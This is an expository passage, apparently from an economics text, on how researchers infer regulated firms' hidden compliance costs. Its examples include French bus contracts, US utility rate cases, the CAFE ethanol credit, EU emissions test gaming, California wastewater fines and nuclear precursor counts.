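In the raw data, average costs were 30% higher in fixed-price networks than in cost-plus networks, a gap Gagnepain and Ivaldi attribute to differences in scale. For a network of average size facing average prices, they estimate that costs were about 4% lower under a fixed-price contract than under a cost-plus one. A regulator who compared only the raw averages would have concluded that fixed-price contracts discouraged operators from cutting costs.

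Most operators were fairly efficient. Thirty-six of the 59 had a θ below 0.2, though the highest was 0.904. In Toulouse, which had a fixed-price contract, θ was 0.158 and effort was 0.125, so managers offset most of the network's disadvantage. Costs there were 1.5% above the minimum, compared with 3.9% in Bordeaux, which had a cost-plus contract.

The 16 networks with the least excess cost all had fixed-price contracts, and 17 of the next 21 had cost-plus contracts. The average θ was similar in the two groups, at 0.096 and 0.116, but excess cost was about zero in the first group and 4% in the second. The model assumes that cost-plus managers made no effort, so the estimates may capture only the extra effort that a fixed price induced.

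Gagnepain and Ivaldi then calculated how much society would gain if each city replaced its contract with the best one a regulator could design. They considered a regulator who knows only the range of possible types and one who knows the operator's exact type. The table gives their results for four cities, in millions of francs.

| City | Current contract | Gain if the regulator knows only the range | Gain if the regulator knows the type |
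|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | Cost-plus | 24.8 | 32.9 |
| Rennes | Cost-plus | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Lille | Fixed-price | −11.5 | 0.0 |
| Toulouse | Fixed-price | −3.2 | 6.2 |

Even the poorly informed regulator could improve on cost-plus in every city for which Gagnepain and Ivaldi report figures. In the fixed-price cities, this regulator's best contract would have been worse than the existing one, and in Lille even perfect information would have added almost nothing. The researchers infer that authorities with fixed-price contracts already knew a lot about their operators. They conclude that cities still using cost-plus would gain from a simple menu of the two contracts.

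These calculations depend on how much a franc of subsidy costs society once the economic harm from the taxes that fund it is included. Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated the extra cost at 0.40 francs on average by assuming that authorities set fares to maximise welfare. That assumption is doubtful because the national government capped fare increases. They did not assume that the authorities had chosen the best contracts.

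### Identification without assumed formulas

Gagnepain and Ivaldi chose the formulas for costs and for the burden of effort partly because they made the model easier to solve. Different formulas might have given different estimates of effort, just as a different link between spending and risk changed the answer for the hypothetical plant. Perrigne and Vuong (2011), in *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model With Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, proved that the Laffont–Tirole model can be identified without assuming such formulas. The data determine the demand function, the cost function, the payment rule, the burden of effort and the distribution of types. Only the social cost of public money also requires an instrument.

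But the analyst has to assume that the regulator already uses the best possible contract. Perrigne and Vuong derive that contract in the supplement to their paper by maximising social welfare when the regulator knows the distribution of types but not the particular firm's type. This contract links each type to the price and other terms it receives, so an analyst who observes the terms can work backwards to the type and then infer the firm's effort from its cost.

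An analyst who assumes that French bus contracts came from an optimal menu could overestimate an operator's efficiency. Under such a menu, only an efficient operator would have a fixed-price contract. But if Gagnepain and Ivaldi are right about the history, an operator in France could have one simply because its city no longer wanted to pay for cost overruns.

Abito (2019), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation*, objects that assuming existing regulation is the best possible also rules out the question regulators most want to ask, which is whether another rule would be better. Perrigne and Vuong let actual contracts deviate from the optimal one but, as Abito notes, only in ways unrelated to the firm's hidden characteristics. Variation in contracts offers a way around the problem. *The provision of wage incentives* (2020), which studies pay contracts, suggests that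 its result on hidden types could also apply to regulatory contracts.

### American power companies between price reviews

Abito uses variation over time within the same firm. He studies American electric utilities from 1988 to 1999. State regulators set the utilities' prices to cover operating costs and a return on investment, in proceedings called rate cases that lasted a little over a year on average. Prices then stayed essentially fixed until the next case, typically for about two years.

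During a rate case, a utility has little reason to save fuel, because the regulator will pass its costs on to customers. Once prices are fixed, the utility keeps whatever it saves. In effect, each utility alternates between a cost-plus contract and a fixed-price one.

The costs fit this account. In comparisons within the same utility and rate case, Abito finds that operating costs were about 5% higher during the case than in the following year. Utilities also burned 4% to 6% more fuel for each unit of electricity. He treats a utility's cost during a rate case, after adjusting for output, input prices and similar factors, as its type, and the subsequent fall in cost as its effort:

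cost during the case = θ

cost between cases = θ − e

These costs are in logarithms, so e is roughly the proportion saved. Abito assumes that the utility makes no effort during the rate case, and that between cases it cuts costs until further savings are not worth the effort. If utilities did make some effort during rate cases, he would mistake part of it for natural efficiency. If they held back between cases for fear of lower prices later, he would overestimate how burdensome effort is. Under his formula for that burden, this overestimate would make the estimated gains from better regulation too small.

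A utility might also have started a rate case because its costs were temporarily high. Costs would then fall without any change in effort. Abito read summaries of about 50 randomly chosen cases and found that most began because of disputes about investment, such as whether to include a new power plant in the utility's assets. He also adjusted statistically for utilities' choice of when to start a case.

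He estimates that replacing full reimbursement with the optimal Laffont–Tirole mechanism would be worth $686 million a year, equivalent to an 11% cut in electricity prices. A single fixed price high enough for every utility would lower generation and pollution costs by a further $203 million, but it would leave utilities with $540 million more in information rents. Letting utilities choose between one fixed price and full reimbursement would capture at least 65% of the gain. About three quarters of utilities, the most efficient ones, would choose the fixed price.

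The $686 million gain is measured against a utility that makes no effort in any year, but in Abito's account utilities work hard between rate cases, so the gain over actual practice could be smaller. Abito also acknowledges that his results depend heavily on the assumed formulas, and that he has not proved that only one set of values solves his main equations. The model fits costs well between rate cases but less closely during them.

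### Effort to save money and effort to prevent harm

Several features of these industries made it possible to infer effort. Effort affected costs that the operators recorded every year, although Gagnepain and Ivaldi think French local authorities had little capacity to check the figures. The firms provided much the same service year after year, so researchers could compare the cost of similar amounts of transport or electricity. The firms also plausibly sought profit, since private companies ran most French networks and the utilities changed their behaviour when they could keep their savings.

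The estimated effort does not measure safety investment. The French cost figures include spare parts and repairs, so if an operator postponed brake repairs to save money, its lower costs would appear in the model as greater efficiency or effort. A fixed-price contract gives managers the same reason to cut useful repairs as wasteful ones, unless accidents or inspections make the cuts expensive.

Saving money can also reduce harm. Training and monitoring drivers, which Gagnepain and Ivaldi count as effort, might prevent crashes as well as waste. In Abito's study, utilities that saved fuel burned less coal and so emitted less sulphur dioxide. He estimates that actual emissions were about 30% higher than they would have been with full effort and a tax on pollution. Whether saving money makes buses more or less safe is unknown, because Gagnepain and Ivaldi did not include accidents in their model.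 Testing whether the 4% saving reduced safety would require crash and maintenance records from comparable networks under both kinds of contract.

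## Carmakers: reading hidden costs from the use of a loophole

American carmakers used to have two ways of meeting the government's fuel-economy standards. They could sell vehicles that burned less fuel, at a cost only they knew, or earn a credit by equipping vehicles to run on ethanol, at a cost outsiders could estimate. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, inferred the first cost from the second. Unlike the study of French buses, theirs did not need a formula for the burden of effort. It measured the cost of saving fuel rather than of preventing accidents, but the same reasoning applies to any rule that a firm can satisfy both by real improvement and by a cheaper workaround whose cost is known.

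### The standard and the ethanol credit

The United States introduced Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975 to reduce its dependence on foreign oil. As Anderson, Fischer and colleagues (2010) explain in *Automobile Fuel Economy Standards*, each company's new cars at first had to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg), rising to 27.5 by 1985. Light trucks, which include minivans and sport utility vehicles, had a lower standard that reached 22.5 mpg in 2008. At the time of Anderson and Sallee's study, a company that missed a standard owed $55 per vehicle for each mpg of the shortfall, so falling short by 1 mpg on a million cars cost $55 million.

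The calculation averages fuel used per mile, according to the formula in Jacobsen (2012), *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*. A 10 mpg vehicle and a 30 mpg vehicle therefore average 15 mpg, not 20.

Congress added the credit to promote energy independence. It applied to flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on gasoline or ethanol. According to the regulator's notice *Fuel economy standards*, a company could gain at most 1.2 mpg from the credit in model years 1993 to 2004. A rule in the Federal Register (2004) extended the credit for four more model years.

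The regulator treated these vehicles as running on ethanol half the time, but Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a 2002 Department of Transportation report that found they ran on gasoline more than 99% of the time. The calculation also inflated their mileage on ethanol. Environmental Defense's *New Administration Policy Increases Oil Dependence And Global Warming* gives the example of an SUV that gets 15 mpg on ethanol but is counted as getting 100. If the same SUV gets 20 mpg on gasoline, its combined rating is about 33 mpg.

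### How the credit reveals the hidden cost

Suppose a carmaker sells only SUVs of this kind. Equipping one for ethanol costs $100, and buyers don't care whether it has the equipment. Without the credit, the fleet averages 20 mpg. If the carmaker equips 12% of its SUVs, the official average rises to 21 mpg, so using the credit to raise the average by 1 mpg costs about $12 per vehicle sold.

The carmaker can also improve its vehicles' true fuel economy, but each further gain is more expensive. Raising it by x mpg costs 10x² dollars per vehicle, a formula that outsiders don't know. If the standard is 21 mpg, the carmaker will raise true fuel economy by 0.6 mpg. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 costs $1.10 per vehicle, while gaining the same 0.1 mpg from the credit costs $1.20. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 would cost $1.30, so the carmaker gets the other 0.4 mpg it needs by equipping about 5% of its vehicles for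 ethanol.

Economists call the cost of a little more of something its marginal cost. A carmaker that uses both methods and wants to comply as cheaply as possible will stop where

marginal cost of real improvement = marginal cost of the credit

An analyst who knows the equipment's price and the government's formula can calculate the right-hand side, $12 per mpg, and so learn the left-hand side without seeing any engineering budget.

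If the government then raises the standard from 21 to 21.2 mpg, the carmaker will meet the whole increase with more ethanol equipment, because further engineering still costs more than $12 per mpg. Its costs rise as the analyst predicts, but its vehicles burn as much gasoline as before. *The cost of CAFE standards* (2009), a blog post, described a seminar that Sallee had given on the work. One reader objected that the cost per gallon saved was infinite, because the credit saved no fuel. The blogger agreed that it saved none but replied that this wasn't the point. Both were right, because an analyst can use the credit to infer what a little more real improvement would cost, even if a slightly stricter standard would produce none.

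### The estimates

The inference works only if a carmaker uses the credit to meet the standard and has room to use more. Anderson and Sallee (2009) report in the working-paper version of the study that the major American carmakers met both conditions in recent years. According to the blog post, much of the paper consisted of checking these conditions, and no company had used the credit up to its limit.

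In the published version, Anderson and Sallee estimate that raising the standard by 1 mpg would have reduced carmakers' profit by $9 to $27 per vehicle. The range was $8 to $28 in the working paper and $8 to $18 in the version Sallee presented at the seminar.

The fine offers a check on these figures, because a company should not spend more than $55 per vehicle to gain 1 mpg if it can pay a $55 fine instead. Anderson and Sallee point out that their estimates passed this test while other recent ones failed. But Jacobsen adds that a violation may also bring lawsuits, damage a company's reputation and weaken its political influence, which could explain why European luxury brands often paid fines while Ford, General Motors and Chrysler did not. The American companies did not agree on whether paying was a legitimate choice. According to the Center for Auto Safety, Chrysler argued in 1982, when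 it wanted a looser truck standard, that the law did not let companies pay instead of complying. Later, once it had met the standards, it argued that General Motors and Ford could just pay. A company that will not consider violating the standard could spend far more than $55 per vehicle to gain 1 mpg.

Engineering estimates are much higher. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration calculated that its new fuel economy standards for light trucks would add $64 to the cost of each vehicle in 2008 and $185 in 2009 (NHTSA (2006)). The standards for those years were 22.5 and 23.1 mpg, according to *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008-2011* (2006). If the agency measured both costs from the same starting point, the extra 0.6 mpg cost $121, or about $200 per mpg.

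Much of the gap could arise because the agency added up the cost of technology, whereas Anderson and Sallee estimated lost profit. If buyers will pay $180 more for a truck that uses less fuel, a $200 improvement lowers the carmaker's profit by only $20. But engineering studies can leave out costs such as retraining mechanics or giving up horsepower that buyers want. A carmaker considers these costs when it decides how much of the credit to use, so the loophole method includes them without the analyst having to list them.

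The blogger converted the result into a cost per gallon. If 1 mpg of real improvement costs the carmaker $20 per car, a car that goes from 25 to 26 mpg saves about 154 gallons over 100,000 miles, at 13 cents per gallon saved. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate by Jacobsen of about $2 per gallon, but that includes losses to buyers as well as to carmakers.

### Where the inference fails

If the carmaker in the example had to reach 22.5 mpg, it would use the full 1.2 mpg of credit and find the remaining 1.3 mpg through engineering. Its marginal cost of real improvement would be $26 per mpg, but an analyst who overlooked the limit on the credit would still report $12. For a company at the limit, the price of the credit is only a lower bound on the hidden cost.

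If a company needs to improve but doesn't use the credit, the price is an upper bound on its marginal compliance cost, provided that it could have started using the credit without a large set-up cost. A company that would exceed the standard anyway, as Honda and Toyota long did, has no marginal compliance cost. If it makes flexible-fuel vehicles, it has another reason, such as demand in regions that sell ethanol, so the cost of the equipment can't be used to infer what fuel savings would cost it.

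The assumption that carmakers minimise cost is harder to check. If real improvements were as expensive as other studies suggest, carmakers that left cheap credits unused were wasting money. Jacobsen offers two explanations. High gasoline prices may have led buyers to choose economical vehicles, so the standard barely constrained carmakers, or carmakers may have had internal problems that kept them from using the credit fully. For instance, a truck division's managers might gain nothing from a credit that helps the whole company.

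If the first explanation is right, Anderson and Sallee's estimate is correct for the years they studied but doesn't apply when gasoline is cheap. Gasoline was cheap in the late 1990s, and Jacobsen finds that the standards substantially affected carmakers then. If the second explanation is right, the estimate is too low even for the years they studied. Both explanations are consistent with unused credits, but only the first implies that a company will use the credit less as gasoline prices rise.

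Even when every condition holds, the method gives a firm's marginal cost, not the amount it has invested. A second carmaker whose real improvements cost 20x² dollars per vehicle, twice as much as the first one's, would stop at an improvement of 0.3 mpg, where its marginal cost is also $12. The analyst would get the same answer for both carmakers, although the first had spent $3.60 per vehicle and the second $1.80. If she knew what the first carmaker's fuel economy would have been without the standard, and that marginal cost rises, she could say that it had spent at most 0.6 × $12, or $7.20, per vehicle, but nobody observes what fuel economy would have been without the standard.

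Fuel economy is also a poor guide to past investment because average mpg doesn't reflect efficiency gains that carmakers use for other purposes. Anderson and colleagues describe about two decades in which the standards hardly changed and engines became considerably more efficient, but carmakers used the gains to make vehicles bigger and more powerful.

### Test results and the road in Europe

Ethanol equipment is useful for estimating hidden costs because it is legal and easy to price. Carmakers in the European Union also found ways to improve their official ratings without saving fuel, but outsiders could not count these methods or estimate their cost.

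In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars. It adopted the limit in 2009 and began to enforce it in 2012. Emissions depend directly on fuel use, and the EU measured both in a laboratory, where a driver took the car through a set series of speeds on a treadmill. Carmakers paid the testing firms. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, list some ways carmakers could improve a result, including taping over the seams in the bodywork, removing side mirrors and overinflating the tyres. Carmakers could also tune an engine to do well at the speeds in the test.

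To find out how much fuel cars used on the road, Reynaert and Sallee obtained records from a Dutch company whose cards drivers use to pay for fuel. At each visit the company recorded the litres bought, and the driver typed in the distance on the odometer. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers. They divided the litres by the distance since the previous visit and compared the result with the car's official rating:

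gap = (road consumption − official consumption) / official consumption

A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that uses 6 has a gap of 50%.

The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was about 12% for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55% for models released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was false.

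Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could affect the size of the gap in any one year but would explain the increase only if their driving had changed relative to everyone else's. The increase remained when Reynaert and Sallee compared versions of the same model and adjusted for the date and the distance driven. When they also adjusted for the car's age, the increase was 34 percentage points rather than about 41.

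The gap is better established than its link to regulation. The rule came in gradually and affected every large carmaker, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The main evidence for the link is timing. Governments had used the same test for about a decade for consumer labels and limits on other pollutants, but the gap grew rapidly only after carbon emissions became a target. Some of the increase may come from technology that saves more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic. Reynaert and Sallee count this as gaming too, but fuel records can't show whether a carmaker chose the technology because of that difference.

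An analyst who trusted the official ratings would have overestimated the real improvement almost threefold and underestimated its cost per gram. Suppose a carmaker spends €350 per car on better engines and its official emissions fall by 20 grams per kilometre. The apparent cost is €17.50 per gram. If 65% of the fall is false, the engines cut emissions by only 7 grams, so the real cost is €50 per gram.

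The loophole argument still applies in principle, since a carmaker that wants to comply cheaply will game the test until cutting measured emissions by another gram costs as much through gaming as through engineering. But the analyst would need to know the cost of gaming, including the risk of scandal, and carmakers have strong reasons to hide it. A regulator also can't count on customers to object. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming made compliance cheaper, which lowered car prices, and buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing cars based on false information.

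### Rewarding only the work that can be measured

Taping over a test car's seams does no good on the road. Rewarding a measure can also backfire when the measured work is useful, as Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers may respond by working harder on basic skills, which the tests cover, and neglecting curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't. (They may also cheat: in 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher passing test answers to her students.)

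The best reward depends on how far the measured work displaces the rest. If the agent doesn't mind risk and does some unmeasured work without being paid for it, Holmström and Milgrom's formula reduces to

best reward = value of measured work − d × value of unmeasured work

Here d is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an hour of recorded inspection at a chemical plant prevents $100 of harm, and an unrecorded hour spent looking into workers' informal worries prevents $80. If each extra hour of inspection displaces half an hour of the other work, the best reward is $60 per hour. If it displaces a full hour, and that hour would have prevented $120 of harm, the best reward is minus $20, because each extra hour of inspection makes the plant more dangerous. A regulator who saw only the inspection records would think safety was improving.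 The same could happen if an AI developer moved staff from unpublished safety work to tests it publishes.

Holmström and Milgrom give an example in which the best reward is none. A client can measure whether her building contractor finishes on time but not how carefully he attends to detail. He is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and will divide it between speed and detail as she asks. Once she offers a bonus for speed, only work on speed earns him extra money, so he stops attending to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, a fixed fee is better than any bonus. This result depends on the two kinds of work being interchangeable to the contractor. If doing one made the other easier, as when inspectors hear about workers' worries on their rounds, d would be negative and the best reward would be more than $100.

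Holmström and Milgrom find support for the theory in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales revenue, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, this difference arises because a restaurant's long-term value is hard to measure. Franchisees look after that value because they own the restaurant, but a manager on commission might neglect it to raise this month's sales.

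They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person has the easily measured tasks and strong incentives while another has the remaining tasks and a fixed wage. A chemical company could do this with two safety teams. A regulator would find this harder to arrange from outside, because the company would still decide how many people to put in each team.

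## California wastewater plants: learning from a change in enforcement

Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, estimated how costly compliance was for Californian wastewater plants from the plants' behaviour before and after a change in enforcement. In the mid-2000s, the fine a plant could expect for a serious violation roughly doubled, and violations fell. They relied on this change because a plant can't buy a credit instead of treating its sewage, so there is no substitute with a known price from which to infer the cost of compliance.

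### Violations and fines

The plants clean household sewage and discharge the water into rivers, lakes and the ocean. Each has a permit that limits the pollutants in its discharge. The plant tests its own discharge and reports the results to one of nine regional water boards, which can fine it. The minimum fine is $3,000 for a serious violation, such as exceeding the copper limit by 20% or more, and for minor violations that occur four or more times in six months. Kang and Silveira studied these kinds of violations at 228 plants run by local governments.

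Within four years, the boards had penalised only 42% of the violations that occurred from 2000 to 2002. Plants sent in their reports on paper, and staff had to type them into a computer. In July 2005 the state launched an online reporting system, and a year later it opened an Office of Enforcement to help the boards. The share of violations that led to a fine then doubled, while the average fine stayed at about $3,200. The average penalty per violation, including unpunished ones, rose by 95% to $2,669. Violations fell from 1.39 per plant per quarter in 2002–2005 to 1.10 in 2009–2014.

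The boards did not always fine plants the same amount for similar violations. Kang and Silveira found 67 fined violations that matched others in the pollutant, the limit and the amount discharged. Almost half of the fines differed by more than 20% from the average for matching violations. The boards may have cared more about pollution in some places, or found some plants easier to punish. They may also have set higher fines where compliance was expensive, because a low fine would have had little effect there. An analyst needs to know the plants' costs to tell these explanations apart.

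### What the plant and the regulator choose

In the model, each plant chooses a level of negligence, a, which is the number of violations it will commit in an average quarter. The actual number also depends on chance events such as storms. Negligence saves the plant θ × b(a), where θ is its type and b is the same for all plants with the same visible characteristics. A plant with a θ of 2 saves twice as much by relaxing its standards as a plant with a θ of 1. The plant knows its θ, but the regulator knows only how θ is distributed among plants of that kind. If e(a) is the fine the plant expects, it becomes more negligent until

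θ × b′(a) = e′(a)

The left side is what the plant saves by allowing one more violation, and the right side is the extra fine it expects.

The regulator sets a schedule of fines for each plant based on its number of violations. She tries to minimise the sum of the harm from pollution, the plant's compliance costs and the burden of imposing fines, which includes staff time and political trouble. If imposing fines were no burden, she could charge every plant for the harm it did without knowing its type. Because it is a burden, she must consider how strongly each type of plant will react to fines.

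### From violations to hidden costs

The analyst sees only the number of violations, so she first has to work out how negligent the plants were. If every plant had averaged 1.39 violations a quarter, about 25% of quarters would have had none and about 1% would have had five or more. The actual shares were 77% and 7%, so most plants must have been much more careful than average and a few much less careful. Kang and Silveira prove that, with enough data, the counts determine the whole distribution of negligence.

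The next step is to compare the distributions before and after the change. Suppose that one more violation raises the expected fine by $1,000 before the change and by $2,000 after it, and that plants with the same visible characteristics behave as shown in this table.

| Plant's rank by negligence | Violations per quarter before | Violations per quarter after | Inferred θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 1 | 1 |
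| 80th percentile | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 95th percentile | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Plants with higher costs are more negligent under both regimes, so the median plant has the same type before and after the change. Only relative costs matter, so the analyst can set the median plant's θ to 1. Before the change, this plant chose two violations, which means that one more would have saved it $1,000. After the change, the plant at the 80th percentile chose two violations when one more would have added $2,000 to its fine. One more violation would therefore have saved it twice as much as the median plant at the same level of negligence, so its θ is 2. Comparing the 80th and 95th percentiles at four violations gives a θ of 4 for the plant at the 95th percentile.

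The table also shows that preventing one more violation costs the median plant more as its violations fall, from about $1,000 when it has two per quarter to about $2,000 when it has one.

This reasoning requires no assumption about what the regulator wants, but it gives exact costs only at certain ranks. For a plant at the 60th percentile, it shows only that θ is between 1 and 2, a case of partial identification. To fill the gaps, Kang and Silveira assume that the regulator chose the schedule that best fit her own preferences. They then estimate how much harm she attributed to a violation and how burdensome she found it to impose a fine. Abito's objection to assuming optimal regulation applies to this step, because the method interprets whatever the boards did as what they preferred. With only 228 plants, Kang and Silveira also had to assume particular formulas for the fines and the distribution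 of negligence, although their proof does not need these formulas.

### What had to stay the same

The comparison works only if the plants' costs did not change for other reasons. Suppose the higher fine alone would have cut the median plant's violations from 2 to 1.5, and cheaper equipment caused the rest of the fall. An analyst who attributed the whole fall to the fine would underestimate how much it cost to prevent violations when the fine was low.

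Kang and Silveira note that 95% of the plants had opened before 1988 and that local governments' investment in sewerage was steady. However, the share of plants with advanced treatment rose from 33% to 40%, and California became drier. After adjusting for these and other observed changes, they find that a plant was about 11 percentage points more likely to go a quarter without violations in 2012–2014 than in 2000. The new system covered the whole state, so they had no unaffected plants for comparison.

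The fitted model matches the fall of about a fifth in average violations. It underpredicts the rise in the share of quarters without violations, which went from 77% to 84% in the data but from 79% to only about 81% in the model. Kang and Silveira calculated these predictions from the plants' characteristics in early 2005, so later upgrades and dry weather may explain part of the difference.

The reform may also have affected plants through publicity, because it made compliance records easier for the public to see, and the managers of a public plant may care more about their reputations than about its budget. Kang and Silveira accept that the "cost" in their model may include career concerns and public scrutiny. If publicity made managers more careful after 2005, the estimated response to fines would include some of that effect.

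The inference also assumes that plants expected the old enforcement regime to continue until it changed. The boards later fined plants for many pre-2006 violations that had initially gone unpunished. If managers had foreseen these fines, they would have responded to the stricter enforcement before 2006, but the share of plants with a clean record barely changed until then.

### Plants' costs and regulators' preferences

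Kang and Silveira estimate that the median plant, when it had almost no violations, would have spent about $1,400 to prevent one more. Regulators valued the harm from a violation at about $3,600 before the reform, by the median estimate, and this did not change significantly afterward. The regulators' estimated cost of imposing an extra dollar in fines fell from about 87 cents to 20 cents, which fits a reform meant to reduce paperwork. But staff costs, where the boards recorded them, averaged only 1.5 cents per dollar of fines. Most of the 87 cents is therefore a reluctance to impose fines, which Kang and Silveira infer from their model rather than measure directly.

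To find out why fines differed so much, Kang and Silveira calculated how much they would vary if every plant faced a regulator with the median preferences. Using the estimates from before the reform, the spread of fines across plants would fall by only 11%, and the margin of error includes no fall at all. They conclude that most of the disparity came from differences in plants' costs. Using the estimates from after the reform, the spread would fall by 50%, so the conclusion is much weaker for that period, when regulators' preferences seem to have mattered about as much as costs.

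A uniform schedule of fines for all plants would reduce violations by about 6% on the earlier estimates and 3% on the later ones, while raising total fines by 1% and 6% respectively. Major plants and those that posed a high threat to water quality would be among those more likely to increase their violations. Kang and Silveira show that a simple schedule with different fines for high-cost and low-cost plants could achieve the same 6% reduction with total fines 2.5% lower than under the uniform schedule. Because a uniform schedule would not increase violations overall, the case for letting regulators use their judgement rests on modest savings and better targeting.

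Even the direction of that effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft of the paper, Kang and Silveira (2018) predicted that a uniform schedule would increase violations by 6% to 19%. Both versions study the same reform, so the prediction depends heavily on how they specified the model.

The boards' fines also rose more than proportionally with the number of violations in a quarter. If the boards had to charge each plant a constant amount per violation, they would have to collect 10% more in fines to keep violations at the same level. With rising fines, the boards can put the most pressure on plants with high costs, which commit the most violations, without charging the others as much.

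### Escalating penalties for air pollution

In California, a plant's past violations had no detectable effect on its fines, so Kang and Silveira could treat each quarter separately. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant's history matters a great deal. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery where a wrongly closed valve caused a benzene leak in 2011. The authorities made the refinery a high-priority violator, a status that brings more inspections and higher fines. When it had another minor release in 2012, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery lost that status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

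A plant in this position compares the cost of investing now with the fines and scrutiny it would avoid later. Suppose an investment would save one violator $200,000 in expected future fines, and would save a similar plant $500,000 because its region is tougher on high-priority violators. If the second plant invests and the first does not, the investment probably costs between $200,000 and $500,000. Observing more plants with different expected savings narrows the range.

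Blundell and colleagues applied this reasoning to quarterly records of about 108,000 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. They estimated from the agencies' past actions what each plant could expect if it invested and if it did not. They assumed that plants' expectations matched these estimates, but assumed nothing about the agencies' aims. Some plants invested repeatedly while others in the same situation rarely did, and the researchers inferred from this difference how much costs varied between plants.

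The method measures the burden of investing in terms of fines. For the largest group, about 44% of plants, the burden equaled a $450,000 fine, and for almost all plants it was between $218,000 and $450,000. In a government survey, plants that spent anything on air-pollution equipment spent about $1.1 million on average. From this difference, Blundell and colleagues infer that a $1 fine may cost a plant about $2.40, because it also brings legal work and damages the plant's reputation. The difference could also mean that their estimate of the burden is too low. Other results suggest that the model leaves out some motives. For instance, two groups that make up 30% of plants appear to benefit from being inspected.

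Escalating penalties can give plants a reason to invest while keeping the fines they actually pay low. Suppose repairing a fault costs $300,000, and the regulator fines a plant when she finds the fault and again if it remains a year later. If the two fines are equal, each must be at least $300,000 to make the repair worthwhile, so even a plant that repairs the fault promptly pays $300,000 in fines. If the first fine is $50,000 and the second is slightly over $300,000, the plant still makes the repair but pays only $50,000 in fines.

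In the simulations, fining all violators the same, with total fines unchanged, increased pollution damage by 164%. The share of plants with high-priority status rose from 1.4% to 31%, although with a wide margin of error. Keeping damage at its original level without escalation would require 519% more in fines. These figures overstate the effect of escalating fines alone, because the simulations also removed the burden of high-priority status itself. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced damage by only about 3%.

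In *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation of High-Dimensional Random Coefficient Models*, Osterhaus (2022) re-estimated the model with a different statistical method and obtained similar results, especially for the simulations. These results make an error in the original statistical method less likely, but they do not test the model's assumptions about plants, because Osterhaus used the same economic model.

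### Hidden costs and visible conduct

Both studies use records of plants' behavior to estimate how much good behavior costs them. In California, 95% of recorded violations came from the plants' own reports. Kang and Silveira consider these reports reliable because the boards inspected 86% of plants at least once a year and employees can go to prison for intentional misreporting. Employees are not personally liable for violations they report honestly. If higher fines had led plants to conceal more violations, the model would have underestimated the cost of compliance. Violations were also common enough for their number to show how negligent plants were, whereas nuclear accidents are too rare for this.

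Blundell and colleagues had less direct evidence of what plants did. They inferred most investments from codes in the enforcement records showing that a plant had resolved an environmental problem, and checked these inferences against Texas records of equipment changes. Smaller improvements, such as better procedures, do not appear in the data, so the simulations would miss any increase in them under a different system of fines.

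Kang and Silveira estimate that compliance cost an average of about $2,500 per plant per quarter, for plants designed to treat an average of 18 million gallons of sewage a day. This figure is the cost of moving from roughly the most negligent behaviour they estimate for a plant of that kind to the level the plant chose. It excludes what the plant would have spent anyway, so total spending on prevention remains unobserved here too.

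## Nuclear plants and oil tankers: when accidents are rare

Serious nuclear accidents, unlike permit violations at wastewater plants, are too rare to show how careful operators are. If a reactor has one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation on average, a country with 100 reactors should expect one accident a century. If every operator then took enough extra care to halve the risk, the chance of going 50 years without an accident would rise from 61% to 78%. A clean record over that period would therefore be only weak evidence of the improvement.

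Even an analyst who knew the old risk exactly would need about 2,000 years of records to detect with any confidence that it had halved. Over that time she would expect 20 accidents at the old risk and 10 at the new one. If she concluded that the risk had fallen whenever she counted 12 or fewer, she would be wrong about 4% of the time when nothing had changed, and she would miss a halving about 21% of the time.

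### Counting precursors

Regulators therefore also count precursors, which are less serious events that could have led to an accident, such as fires and emergency shutdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, counted 14 special inspections that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in 2010 after troubling events, equipment problems and security shortcomings. Minor events are far more common. If each of the 100 reactors has one precursor a year, a drop by half would be obvious within a year or two.

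The count is useful only if precursors move with serious risk:

accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

In the example, the second term is 1 in 10,000. Engineers estimate it by tracing the failures that could follow each initial fault and assigning them probabilities, because there have been too few whole-plant accidents to measure it directly. If operators prevent half of every kind of precursor, the accident rate halves. But if they prevent only the harmless half, the remaining precursors are twice as dangerous on average and the accident rate stays the same. Anyone who treats incidents with AI systems as precursors of a catastrophe assumes that the average danger of an incident stays the same.

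An unplanned shutdown can be a precaution as well as a precursor, so an operator that shuts its reactor down at the first sign of trouble may have more of them than a careless one. Some counts also depend on the operators' own reports. French plants must declare deviations from safety standards, but *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* points out that some go undetected and that managers may have reasons not to report the ones they find.

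### Safe plants and lax inspectors

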